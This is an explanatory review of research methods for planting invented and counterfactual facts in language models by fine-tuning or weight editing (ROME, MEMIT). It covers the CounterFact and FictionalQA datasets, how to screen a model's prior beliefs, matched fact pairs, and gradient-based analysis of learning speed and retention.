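# Invented Facts and Contradicting Facts as Planted Knowledge in Language Models

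## What it means to plant a new fact or a contradicting fact

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn facts while being trained to predict text. To study how a model learns a fact, what makes it lose that fact and which document the fact came from, researchers often plant facts themselves. They choose a fact that the model does not yet produce, then either train the model on text that states it or directly change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both methods count as *injection*. A planted fact may be about people or things that do not exist, or it may be a false claim about real ones that contradicts something the model has already learned.

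Experimenters plant facts because usually nobody can tell where a model learned something. A model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" has probably seen the Space Needle mentioned in many documents, and no label marks the ones it learned the location from. An experimenter who wrote the documents knows which ones contain the fact, and also how often the model saw it, in what wording and when. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built a test on this idea in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, with the caveat that a model can also infer a fact from a related one. For example, it might infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

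### Triples and probabilities

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) writes as (s, r, o). In the fact that French was the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the subject is her name, the relation is "mother tongue" and the object is "French". To test a model, the experimenter turns the subject and relation into a prompt, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and looks at what the model predicts next.

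The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Researchers usually measure whether the model knows the fact by the next-token probability of "French" after that prompt. "Knows" means little more than that here, so knowledge comes in degrees. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly, and the right answer had an average probability of only 27%. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model that gives an answer 10% of the time knows it, and there is no natural cutoff. The probability of an answer before injection is its *prior*.

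Many experiments use the logarithm of the probability instead. If an answer's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the model will still almost never produce it, but the log-probability rises by 4.6, so it shows learning long before the answers change. The log-probabilities of individual tokens can also be added to give the log-probability of a long answer or a whole sentence. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill et al., 2026) uses log-probabilities to track planted facts after the model has stopped answering questions about them.

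A model gets most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. A *natural fact* is one the model learned in pretraining without an experimenter's intervention. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text, and it is the most common way to plant a fact. One variant, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on many generated documents that all treat the planted claim as true.

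*Knowledge editing* skips the documents and changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer. ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. A vector k∗ stands for the subject and should retrieve a vector v∗ that makes the model predict the new object. ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces and Λ has whatever value makes Ŵk∗ equal v∗. Among all the matrices that return the new answer for this subject, this one disturbs the table's other entries least (in the least-squares sense). ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT makes thousands of edits together.

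### Danielle Darrieux and Sylvan Myrthil

The natural fact is that Darrieux's mother tongue is French. A *counterfactual fact* replaces French with English. French, the answer the model gave before, is then the *old object*, and English is the *new object*. This example is the first record in CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues published with ROME. *CollabEdit* (2024) prints the record in full, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) still uses it.

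Planting a contradicting fact usually also changes what a model says about related facts. *SWEA* (2024) reports a test in which several editing methods made Darrieux a native English speaker in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the model then completed a sentence about her birthplace. It gave London after the MEMIT edit, Oxford after SWEA's own edit, and still France after an edit with a method called GRACE. London is a reasonable conclusion from the false premise, since a native English speaker may well come from England, but the model no longer gives her true country of birth.

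*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to create *fictional facts* by rewriting CounterFact sentences around imaginary names. The sentence about Darrieux's mother tongue became "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". No pretraining document mentions Myrthil, so there is no old object to displace.

But the Myrthil sentence differs from the false Darrieux sentence in more than the lack of a contradiction. Both the person and the language are imaginary, so the model has to learn a new object as well as a new subject. The answer also repeats the man's first name, which may make it easier to guess. If Myrthil's mother tongue were English, the two sentences would differ only in their subject, and a difference in how the model learned them would be much easier to interpret.

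### Two questions instead of one

The contrast between a new fact and a contradicting fact conflates whether the model knows the subject with whether the claim goes against what the model expects. These can vary separately, so there are four possible cases.

| | No conflict with what the model expects | Conflict with what the model expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject unknown to the model** | An invented person with an ordinary mother tongue | An invented metal that melts when cooled |
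| **Subject known to the model** | Danielle Darrieux with a true detail that the model fails to produce | Danielle Darrieux with English as her mother tongue |

The metal comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who call it Zorvathine and have it melt when cooled below −10 °C. Models have no training data about Zorvathine, but they are trained on text about metals, which melt when heated. Both cells in the top row hold fictional facts by the usual definition, but only the invented person is a neutral addition. O'Neill and colleagues list as a limitation that most of their invented facts deliberately conflict with world knowledge, and the unmodified model answered only 4% of the questions about them correctly. A result about Zorvathine is therefore partly a result about contradiction.

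A true but obscure detail about Darrieux is an *unknown real fact*. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark of such facts, BLANK, from 776 documents. Some are passages for which the paper's model could answer none of the associated questions, and others are wiki pages that appeared after its training ended. If a new page describes a person nobody had written about before, the model has no more prior information about that person than about an invented one, so the fact belongs in the top row even though it is true.

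Whether a fact is true does not determine where it falls on the conflict axis either. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowingly Wrong* that a real update and a false fact look the same to a model if both contradict what it has learned. In COUNTER, their benchmark for overwriting, Hou and colleagues define conflict entirely by what the model writes. They have the model draft a wiki page on a subject, with any errors left in, and then rewrite that draft with different names, dates and numbers. The result contradicts the model's own version, whatever the real page contains.

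CounterFact gives weaker assurance that a planted falsehood contradicts what the model already predicts. In Meng and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22% of records before any editing, and GPT-J did so in 16%.

Both axes are matters of degree. A name can appear in a model's training data twice or ten thousand times. Even before any training on a particular person, a French-sounding name probably raises the odds the model assigns to "French". Clemente and colleagues acknowledge that treating conflict as binary simplifies the range of real-world cases.

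### Why the cell matters

Hou and colleagues criticize earlier work for tending to "omit or conflate" acquiring new knowledge and overwriting old knowledge. This makes it harder to interpret results that seem to disagree. Clemente and colleagues report that full fine-tuning needed twice as many passes through the data to teach contradicting facts as to teach non-contradicting ones. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, reports that models learned updated knowledge more readily than wholly unknown knowledge. A reader who treats both results as the same comparison between new and contradicting facts has to conclude that one of them is wrong.

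They compared different cells, though. In *MMKU-Bench* the updates revise attributes of entities the model already knows, while the unknown knowledge is entirely new, so the two conditions differ in the model's familiarity with the subject as well as in conflict. *MMKU-Bench* offers the explanation that a known subject gives the model something to attach the revision to.

In the training experiments of Clemente and colleagues, the non-contradicting facts seem to come from CounterFact itself and not from the Myrthil sentences, so both the contradicting and the non-contradicting facts are about real subjects. Their main model, GPT-2 small, may not have known those subjects well, since the researchers could extract only 600 facts that it already had. The contradicting facts overwrite facts that the researchers had just fine-tuned into the model, not natural facts such as Darrieux's mother tongue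 being French, which the model learned over the whole of pretraining. Both findings can be true, but their average would not describe any actual experiment.

It also matters whether the fact is trained into the weights or supplied in the prompt. In the *MMKU-Bench* experiments, models given the knowledge in the prompt did worse on updates than on unknown knowledge, the reverse of the order found with training.

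### Where the two kinds came from

The two kinds of planted fact come from separate lines of research with nearly opposite aims. CounterFact came from knowledge editing, where researchers worried that existing tests were too easy. Peter Hase and colleagues had observed in 2021 that standard benchmarks often tested whether an editor could install an answer to which the model already assigned a high probability. Meng and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they compiled false facts that generally score lower than the true ones before editing. They built 21,919 records from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts and paraphrased prompts, and drew each false object from the same relation as the true one, so that one language replaces another, for example.

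The rest of a record checks whether an edit changed a fact or only a word. Paraphrased prompts test whether the model also produces "English" after "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". Ten neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects who share the old object, such as Léon Blum and Montesquieu, and the model should still give their mother tongue as French. The dataset's purpose was to grade editing methods, not to show how models ordinarily learn. Later researchers who use it to study ordinary learning are working with facts that its makers chose because they were hard to install.

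Akyürek and colleagues studied *fact tracing*, the task of finding the training examples from which a model learned a given fact, which they call the fact's *proponents*. In their method, "novel fact injection", the experimenter finds facts that a pretrained model has not learned, turns each into training examples, and fine-tunes the model until it has memorised them. Those examples are then the proponents by construction. A fact the model has already partly learned works poorly here, because fine-tuning on it changes the model little and leaves a tracing method little to detect. The team used real facts the model had not learned and, for tighter control, facts about made-up entities.

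The two lines of research have since overlapped. *Counterfact*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shares its name with the editing benchmark but is meant for evaluating tracing methods. It has separate versions for three open models.

### What an experimenter has to find out

Whether a planted fact suits a given experiment depends partly on how many exposures the model needs before it produces the new answer. It also depends on *interference*, the loss or distortion of other knowledge that an injection causes. When Meng and colleagues inserted the claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, two of the older editing methods also made the model describe Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, as a medical scientist.

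Then there is survival, since models rarely stop training once the experimenter has finished. *Retention* is the share of the original gain that remains after further training. In log-probabilities, it is

retention = (later value − value before injection) / (value just after injection − value before injection)

so that 1 means nothing has gone and 0 means the model is back where it started. A counterfactual fact can fail in a way that a fact about Myrthil cannot. Darrieux's mother tongue may go back to French, which is *reversion*, whereas Myrthil has no earlier answer to return to. It may also turn into Italian, neither the old answer nor the new one, and that is *drift*.

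The hardest question is whether a model stores and uses planted facts the same way it does facts that nobody planted. Most people who plant facts want to learn about the unplanted ones, and the inference fails if the two are stored or used differently. There is some reason to worry about contradicting facts in particular. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assert false outcomes of recent events, and it asserted them even on questions it had not seen in training. For some of those events, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity) still scored the true outcome above the false one.

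## Writing matched facts and checking what the model already believes

Testing the effect of contradiction fairly requires pairs of planted facts that are nearly identical except for their subjects. For example, Darrieux and Myrthil could both be given English as their mother tongue. The best-known datasets lack such pairs because they were built for other purposes, so researchers will probably have to write their own.

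### From a relation to a pair of sentences

The first step is to choose a relation that allows only one answer per subject. Otherwise, the new object may not contradict anything (a guitarist can also play the violin). The wording should also have only one meaning. For example, one CounterFact record claims that a Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", which refers to a kind of music in Wikidata, the record's source database. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make this edit, GPT-2 XL generated text about pastoral landscapes and GPT-J generated text about grazing livestock.

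The new object should come from the same category as the old one, as it does in CounterFact. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) uses a stricter rule, drawing candidates from the true object's Wikidata category and keeping the four to which GPT-2 XL gives the lowest probability. This produced 21,308 false triples that the model is very unlikely to complete by itself. But the rule also tends to select odd answers, which may be hard to teach for reasons unrelated to contradiction.

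A randomly drawn replacement can be implausible even when it is the right type, so a date also needs to fall within a plausible range. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) swapped entities of the same type in facts about Czech and Slovak life. The swaps moved the Battle of White Mountain from 1620 to 2013 and dated an album by the singer Karel Kryl to 1848, before he was born. They gave models these facts in the prompt, without any training, and asked the models to put them into sentences. One model wrote 1620 anyway and rejected the album date.

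After choosing the relation and the new object, the experimenter writes one sentence and fills it in twice, once with a real subject and once with an invented one. Existing parallel datasets don't match their facts this closely. GEM's *Shared Task*, a 2024 competition in generating text from data, supplied its inputs in three versions: factual, counterfactual with entities swapped within their class, and fictional with made-up entities. Kochelka and colleagues used the same method and obtained 912 complete sets of three. The versions in each set share relations and entity types, but the objects change along with the subjects, so the fictional version has an invented answer too. In COUNTER, by contrast, Hou and colleagues give a real subject an invented object. They attribute the game *Resident Evil Village* to the made-up Aetheris Studios instead of Capcom, so the model has to learn an unfamiliar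 name and overwrite a familiar one at the same time.

Each fact should be written in several paraphrases, because a model trained on a single sentence learns its wording along with the fact. ParaRel's templates are convenient because they are written for a relation and work with any subject, so both facts in a pair can use the same ones. If a language model paraphrases the two sentences separately, it will probably word them differently, and the pair will no longer match.

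The training data must exclude some of the paraphrases and all of the test questions. For testing, CounterFact sets aside two paraphrases per record, neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the old object, and ten generation prompts that give the model a chance to use the fact without asking for it. A fictional fact has no old object, so the simplest solution is to test both members of a pair with the counterfactual member's neighbourhood prompts.

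A good test question also has different answers before and after the injection. Hou and colleagues changed the release year of *Resident Evil Village* from 2021 to 2034 and that of its predecessor from 2017 to 2029. This widened the gap between the games from four years to five, so a question about the gap can show which dates the model used. If both dates had moved by twelve years, the answer would have been four years in either case.

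Using a language model to grade answers can bias the scores. Kochelka and colleagues had two models grade the same texts for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The penalty for counterfactual inputs was 0.05 points with one grader and 0.18 with the other, so the choice of grader more than tripled the apparent effect. For short answers, experimenters can skip the grader and use the probabilities that the tested model assigns to each answer.

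The last step before training is to record the probability of every candidate answer after every prompt. Later tests for reversion require the old object's starting probability, and tests for drift require those of the other candidates. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so long answers tend to start lower than short ones. The easiest way to avoid this is to choose candidates with the same number of tokens.

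### Three published sets

CounterFact's records are one-sentence claims. In one, the prompt is "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", the old object is Microsoft and the new object is Apple. Models sometimes assign the false object a higher probability even before any editing, so the user has to check whether a particular model rates Microsoft as more likely than Apple.

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) needed passages that could not have appeared in a partly trained model's training data. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions of real entities, based on Wikipedia, and asked it to write more than twenty sentences that followed the same pattern but replaced the real named entities with new ones. They kept a passage only if at least five of its sentences ended in something a model could be asked to fill in. Their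 Fictional Knowledge dataset has 120 passages, each with nine paraphrases and fifteen test sentences, for a total of 1,800 test sentences. Of the fifteen, five are copied from the passage, five are reworded from it, and five require combining several of its statements.

One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by Zorgon and Calidus. The politicians are invented, but Mars, Deimos, Ganymede and Callisto are real names. One test sentence mentions an agreement with "one of Mars' moons, namely", and the correct completion is Deimos. Mars has only two moons, so a model that knows some astronomy has a good chance of answering correctly without seeing the passage. A Martian government with fifty provinces also contradicts nearly everything a model will have read about Mars.

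Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wanted less futuristic material for *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*. Their dataset, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *FictionalQA*, consists of documents about events that might have happened on Earth. They had GPT-4o write 100 short premises, each from a given year and a few random words, and told it to avoid space travel, time travel and other science-fiction tropes. GPT-4o then expanded each premise into a fact sheet of people, places and events, and then into fifteen documents: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts.

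There were five questions per document, 7,500 in all. Each item has an invented fact written as a statement, a question about it, a short answer, a longer answer, and an identifier linking it to its document and event. Kirchenbauer and colleagues then had GPT-4o attempt every question without the document. They removed the questions it answered correctly and any exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

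In the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the larger models beat chance on the multiple-choice questions before any training on the documents, probably because some wrong options were easy to rule out. When a model was trained on two thirds of the events, its accuracy rose almost as much on questions about the remaining third as on questions about the events it had seen. The model may have learned the general character of the invented world, or the events may overlap more than intended. Either way, a rise in accuracy on a fictional question does not prove that the model learned that fact. An experiment therefore needs some matched facts that are never planted, to measure how much accuracy rises without planting.

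### Screening the old object and the invented subject

A counterfactual fact needs an old object that the model holds firmly. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, noticed that on CounterFact prompts a model's top answers are sometimes within 0.03 of each other in probability, so that even a correct answer may be close to a guess. They required the true answer to lead the runner-up by at least 0.1. In the dataset's training portion, 1,434 items met the criterion for GPT-2 XL and 4,939 for Llama3-8B. (Wen and Zhang write that they "filter out" these items, which could mean the opposite, but the higher count for the more knowledgeable model only makes sense if these are the items they kept.)

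From these they sampled 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone. For GPT-2 XL, the true answers had an average probability of 0.407 in the first group and 0.409 in the second, so the groups were closely matched before editing. This kind of matching is useful and takes little work.

A lead of 0.1 is still a modest requirement, since an answer with a probability of 0.25 passes if the next one has 0.15. The Windows Mobile record, which Wen and Zhang use as their worked example, fails because the original model gave Microsoft 0.258 and Nokia 0.201, a lead of under 0.06. Requiring the lead on every paraphrase would better test whether the model holds the fact or has only learned one phrase.

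Checking what the model already believes is especially important for recent events. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts from Wikipedia's current events portal and kept the 12 for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. False versions of the other eight would not have counted as contradictions, because the model had no strong expectation for them to contradict.

Screening has to be repeated for each model. Hou and colleagues built BLANK and COUNTER around Qwen3-4B, and another model may have already learned some of the "novel" material or may lack the beliefs that COUNTER overwrites. They also have the model draft its own page, but one draft can include guesses that the model would not repeat. Sampling several drafts and keeping the details that recur would help.

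The invented name in a fictional fact should give the model almost no information about the answer, so that the prior is nearly uninformative. The possible answers will still have unequal probabilities, because almost anyone described in English text is more likely to have English than Kurdish as a mother tongue. A sensible baseline is each answer's average probability over many other invented names in the same sentence. If "English" is much more or less likely after the chosen name than it is on average after the others, the name carries information and the experimenter should pick another.

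Asking a model whether a fact is new to it does not work well enough. Kochelka and colleagues asked nine models to label inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual. The best model was right 54% of the time and the small models 33–36%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The test is hard because it uses obscure local facts, but obscure facts are the ones an experimenter most needs to check.

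### A classifier for novel, familiar and conflicting facts

Clemente and colleagues instead tried to use the model's internal state to classify sentences as novel, familiar or conflicting. They ran each sentence through GPT-2 and computed the gradients, which indicate how training on that sentence would change the model, without applying the change. For every layer, they summarised the activations and gradients by their mean, spread, extremes and quartiles. A simple classifier using these summaries was 94.7% accurate on a pretrained GPT-2 and 99.5% accurate on a fine-tuned one.

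The higher figure is less impressive than the lower one because the classifier may have been detecting recent training more than knowledge. The fine-tuned model had just trained on the 1,000 facts in the familiar class, and Clemente and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted them, leaving gradients near zero for sentences it had seen.

The novel class has a problem too, because a classifier can identify its sentences by their fantasy vocabulary, regardless of the model's prior knowledge. To create the class, Clemente and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite CounterFact sentences with the old and new versions "as far as possible from each other". For example, a sentence about reaching the Autonomous University of Madrid through Spain became one about reaching the Floating Academia of Zephyria through the Cloud Realms. Matched sentences would be a much harder and more useful test.

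Internal activity may not be necessary. Clemente and colleagues reached 98.3% on the pretrained model using only its output probabilities, with 1,204 features per sentence. Just four of those features, the probabilities of the actual tokens, gave 85.2%. An experimenter who has recorded the candidate probabilities already has much of the relevant information.

### Names that spoil a pair

The same GPT-3.5 prompt gives "Hamed Habib's religious values strongly emphasize Atheism" as a sample answer, but the name is not really invented. Hamed and Habib are both common names, and real people almost certainly have the combination. The name also makes Islam a likely completion, so the supposedly novel fact conflicts with what a model would predict. If the pretraining text is public, searching it for the full name detects the first problem, and the baseline over other invented names detects the second.

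One generated fact gives Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue as "Sylvan". Because the answer repeats his first name, the model may seem to learn this fact quickly when it is mostly copying. Another generated sentence, "Lorien Ilithar was born amidst the Elvish", is too unclear for a reader to tell what question it answers.

Differences in token length are easier to overlook. A famous name may take up two or three tokens and an invented one six, so the model must attach the fact to a longer and stranger subject. Clemente and colleagues handled answers of varying length by scoring the last three tokens of each sentence. With a one-token answer such as "French", that window also covers two tokens of the relation.

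### One set of four, from start to finish

The following set uses made-up probabilities. The planted claim is that someone's main instrument is the violin. The claim includes the word "main" because Jimi Hendrix could have played both the guitar and the violin, but only one could have been his main instrument. The prompt is "The main instrument of X is the", where X is one of four subjects.

The counterfactual fact is that Hendrix played the violin, which replaces the guitar. The fictional fact can use the name Dorrel Haskett, supposing that a search finds nobody with that name and that it has about as many tokens as Hendrix's. Anna Weber would be a poor choice because many real people have that name. Kathleen Parlow, a Canadian violinist born in 1890, is the candidate for a real fact that the model does not know. For reference, the experimenter also measures the natural fact that Yehudi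 Menuhin played the violin, but does not plant it. Across fifty other invented names, the unmodified model gives violin an average probability of 0.07.

| Subject | Kind of fact | Guitar | Piano | Violin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jimi Hendrix | Counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Keep: guitar leads by 0.66 |
| Dorrel Haskett | Fictional | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Keep: violin is close to the average |
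| Kathleen Parlow | Unknown real | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 | Replace: violin is three times the average |
| Yehudi Menuhin | Natural | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.78 | Keep: violin leads by 0.72 |

The model seems to know something about Parlow already. Camilla Urso, a nineteenth-century violinist, replaces her after scoring 0.08 for violin.

The experimenter then repeats the check on the paraphrases and drops "X performed on the", because the model mostly continues it with "stage" rather than an instrument. Five other templates pass. The experimenter uses three for training, with identical wording for Hendrix, Haskett and Urso, and keeps two for testing. A second set, built the same way around other musicians, stays out of training.

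The two facts still differ in where violin starts, at 0.06 for Haskett and 0.01 for Hendrix. Part of this gap arises because guitar is more probable for Hendrix, which leaves less probability for other answers. If guitar rises from 0.24 to 0.71 and the other answers shrink in proportion, violin falls to about 0.023. The rest of the drop means that the model gives violin an especially low probability for Hendrix, even compared with other instruments. Using cello or trumpet as the new object might reduce this remaining drop. The proportional drop occurs with any old object the model strongly favors, so the experimenter has to record both starting values and account for them when comparing how fast the two facts are learned.

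## Measuring how fast each kind is learned

After recording the starting probabilities, the experimenter can plant the violin claim about Hendrix and about Haskett and count how many exposures the model needs to learn each one. An *exposure* is one training update on a text that states the fact. The count depends heavily on the criterion for having learned the fact, and there are at least three reasonable criteria.

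*Gain per exposure* is the rise in the new answer's log-probability divided by the number of exposures. It suits experiments in which a large model sees a fact only a few times, too few for its answers to change. *Time to first place* is the number of exposures until the new answer is more probable than any other, which is when a model set to give its most probable answer switches to "violin". *Time to held-out answers* is the number of exposures until the model answers questions whose wording never appeared in training, such as the two templates kept back for Hendrix and Haskett. A model that has learned only one sentence can do well on the other measures without being able to answer these questions.

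These measures can rank the two kinds of fact in opposite orders. A counterfactual fact can gain log-probability faster than a fictional one but take longer to become the model's top-ranked answer.

### How a strong rival changes the arithmetic

A model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

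Training on a sentence that ends in "violin" reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct token. If "new" stands for that token, the loss is

L = −ln p_new = −z_new + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

To see how the loss responds to a single score z_i, differentiate the two terms. The first contributes −1 if i is the new answer and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_i. Therefore

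∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

where y is the "one-hot" target, equal to 1 for the new answer and 0 for everything else.

Gradient descent moves each quantity against its gradient. Suppose, for simplicity, that it could adjust the scores directly. The new answer's score would rise at the rate 1 − p_new, and the score of its strongest rival would fall at the rate p_rival. The gap between the two scores equals ln(p_rival / p_new), because the sum in the softmax cancels, and it closes at the rate

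(1 − p_new) + p_rival = 1 + (p_rival − p_new)

So a strong rival widens the gap but also makes it close faster. The faster rate doesn't fully compensate, because it stays between 1 and 2 as long as the rival leads, while the gap can grow without limit as the new answer's probability approaches zero.

Here is a toy case with made-up probabilities. One unit of training means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

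| | Counterfactual fact | Fictional fact |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival at the start | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| New answer at the start | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gap to close | ln 45 = 3.8 | ln 6 = 1.8 |
| Initial closing rate | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| Units until a tie, at the initial rate | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Initial gain in the new answer's log-probability, per unit | 1.77 | 0.99 |

The times of 2.0 and 1.4 units are lower bounds, because both closing rates fall to 1 as the two answers approach equal probability. Calculating the scores in small steps, and assuming the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens, gives ties at about 2.5 and 1.6 units.

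The last row of the table comes from the same gradient. The new answer's log-probability rises at the rate Σ_i (y_i − p_i)², which is roughly 0.98² + 0.90² for the counterfactual fact and 0.95² + 0.30² for the fictional one. Reducing the probability of a dominant rival frees a lot of probability, some of which goes to the new answer. After one unit of training, the counterfactual answer has risen from 0.02 to about 0.10, a fivefold increase, but its rival still has 0.75. The fictional answer has risen only from 0.05 to 0.12, and its rival has fallen to 0.23. The counterfactual fact therefore gains more per exposure but clearly takes longer to become the most likely answer.

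### What the toy case leaves out

Facts share many of the same weights, so a training update on one planted fact also changes the scores for the others. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) uses a simplified model of fine-tuning that separates a shift common to all the new facts from a margin specific to each one. The number of facts trained together affects how the shift and the margins develop. When accuracy on old facts reached its lowest point, a model trained on 125 new individuals recalled 89% of the new facts, while one trained on 500 recalled 38%. An experimenter who plants 50 counterfactual facts and 500 fictional ones is therefore changing the number of facts as well as their kind.

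The toy case also assumes that the model can attach an answer to either subject equally easily. Hendrix appears in thousands of the model's training documents, so it probably has a rich internal representation of him that many different phrasings activate. It has no such representation of Haskett, and may spend much of the first exposures learning to treat an unfamiliar string of tokens as a person. This could slow learning of the fictional fact, especially as measured on held-out questions. But a rich representation may also support the old answer in several ways, in which case changing the model's answer to one phrasing would leave it answering "guitar" to others. We can't tell from the gradient on the scores which effect is larger.

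### Gain per exposure and how it fades

Chang and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed measurements so far of how much a model gains from each exposure to a fictional fact. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate states. Every 100 steps, they inserted some of their invented passages into a batch of 2,048 text sequences, about four million tokens. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, another 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the last 40 appeared once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for long enough to measure forgetting.

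OLMo's optimizer uses momentum, so the effect of an exposure builds up over several steps. Chang and colleagues therefore took the highest log-probability in the 50 steps after each exposure and subtracted the log-probability just before the exposure. They call the difference *effectivity*.

Each exposure produced a sudden rise, then a decline, and the model learned a fact as what remained of these rises added up. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for reworded sentences and smallest for questions that combined several statements. Paraphrasing the passages almost removed the difference between copied and reworded sentences. The first exposure also tended to produce the largest rise, so an experiment with one exposure per fact will overestimate how quickly the model learns from repeated exposures.

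A 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model. But after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo gained no more from an exposure than it had after about 170 billion, even when Chang and colleagues used the same learning rate at both stages. This result is useful for anyone who can plant facts at only one point in a training run, although it doesn't cover the very beginning of pretraining.

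Identical repetitions raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did on all three kinds of test sentence. The advantage faded, and the two were at a similar level 2,000 steps into the experiment. Some of the difference may come from the passages, because each condition used its own set of 40 passages.

To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues measured retention, R, at t steps after the peak. It fell along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

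R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, the decay constant a was 0.25 for copied sentences after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases. At 0.25, half of the original gain disappears between the 10th and the 1,000th step after the peak. For questions that combined statements the constants were lower, at 0.20 and 0.15, so the knowledge that was slowest to build up also lasted longest. (The paper calls this a power law, but a straight line against log time is strictly a logarithmic decay.)

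If the lines for copied sentences continued, the gain would reach zero after about 105 billion tokens for identical repetitions and 230 billion for paraphrases. These are long extrapolations, since the first corresponds to about 25,000 steps and the measurements covered roughly 1,500. Chang and colleagues use them to suggest that models know so little about rarely mentioned subjects because a model loses the gain from one mention before it sees the next if the two are far enough apart.

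Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the model gain more from each exposure but also forget faster. For copied sentences after identical repetitions, the point at which the gain was projected to reach zero fell from 105 billion tokens to under 3 billion. Fine-tuning usually uses small batches, so a fact may look quick to learn partly because it is measured before most of the forgetting happens.

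Chang and colleagues tracked only log-probabilities, not what the model would write, and they planted no counterfactual facts. In a later experiment, O'Neill and colleagues scored answers and found a much larger advantage for varied text. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last one, the model answered 36.8% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if it had trained on varied examples, and 2.9% if it had trained on repeated statements. An experimenter who teaches each fact with a single repeated sentence may therefore see log-probability rise fast but find very little usable knowledge soon afterwards.

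### Unknown real facts have different speeds

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues compared how quickly a model learns facts it lacks and facts it already has. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question 170 times, with different example questions in the prompt and some randomness in most of the answers. If no answer was right, they classified the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 question-answer pairs for 50 passes through the data (*epochs*), varying the proportion of unknown facts.

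The model's accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then it answered most of the known training questions correctly, but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had learned them all. This compares the unknown facts with facts that needed very little teaching. For many of the known facts, the model already ranked the correct answer first, so in the terms of the toy case there was no gap to close. That weakens the result as evidence that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach new facts, which is how readers often take it. Gekhman and colleagues also timed learning on the training questions themselves, so their results don't show how soon the model could answer a reworded question.

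They decided against using invented facts. They argued that facts with both an invented subject and an invented object represent only a small part of new knowledge, because a model has usually already learned something about the subject. Giving a real subject a false object may overwrite a fact instead of adding one. Their unknown facts don't entirely avoid overwriting, though. When asked where a place called Benedict is, the model variously answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so it had no consistent wrong answer to displace. The correct answer was Hubbard County. If the model had answered Louisiana all 170 times, the fact would still have been classed as unknown, even though teaching the correct answer would have meant displacing a confident wrong one.

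Learning the unknown facts also made the model less accurate. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at its best epoch but 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Removing the unknown facts from mixed training sets made little difference if training stopped early, because the model had hardly learned them by then. An experimenter who trains until the model has learned the slowest fact may therefore be testing a considerably damaged model.

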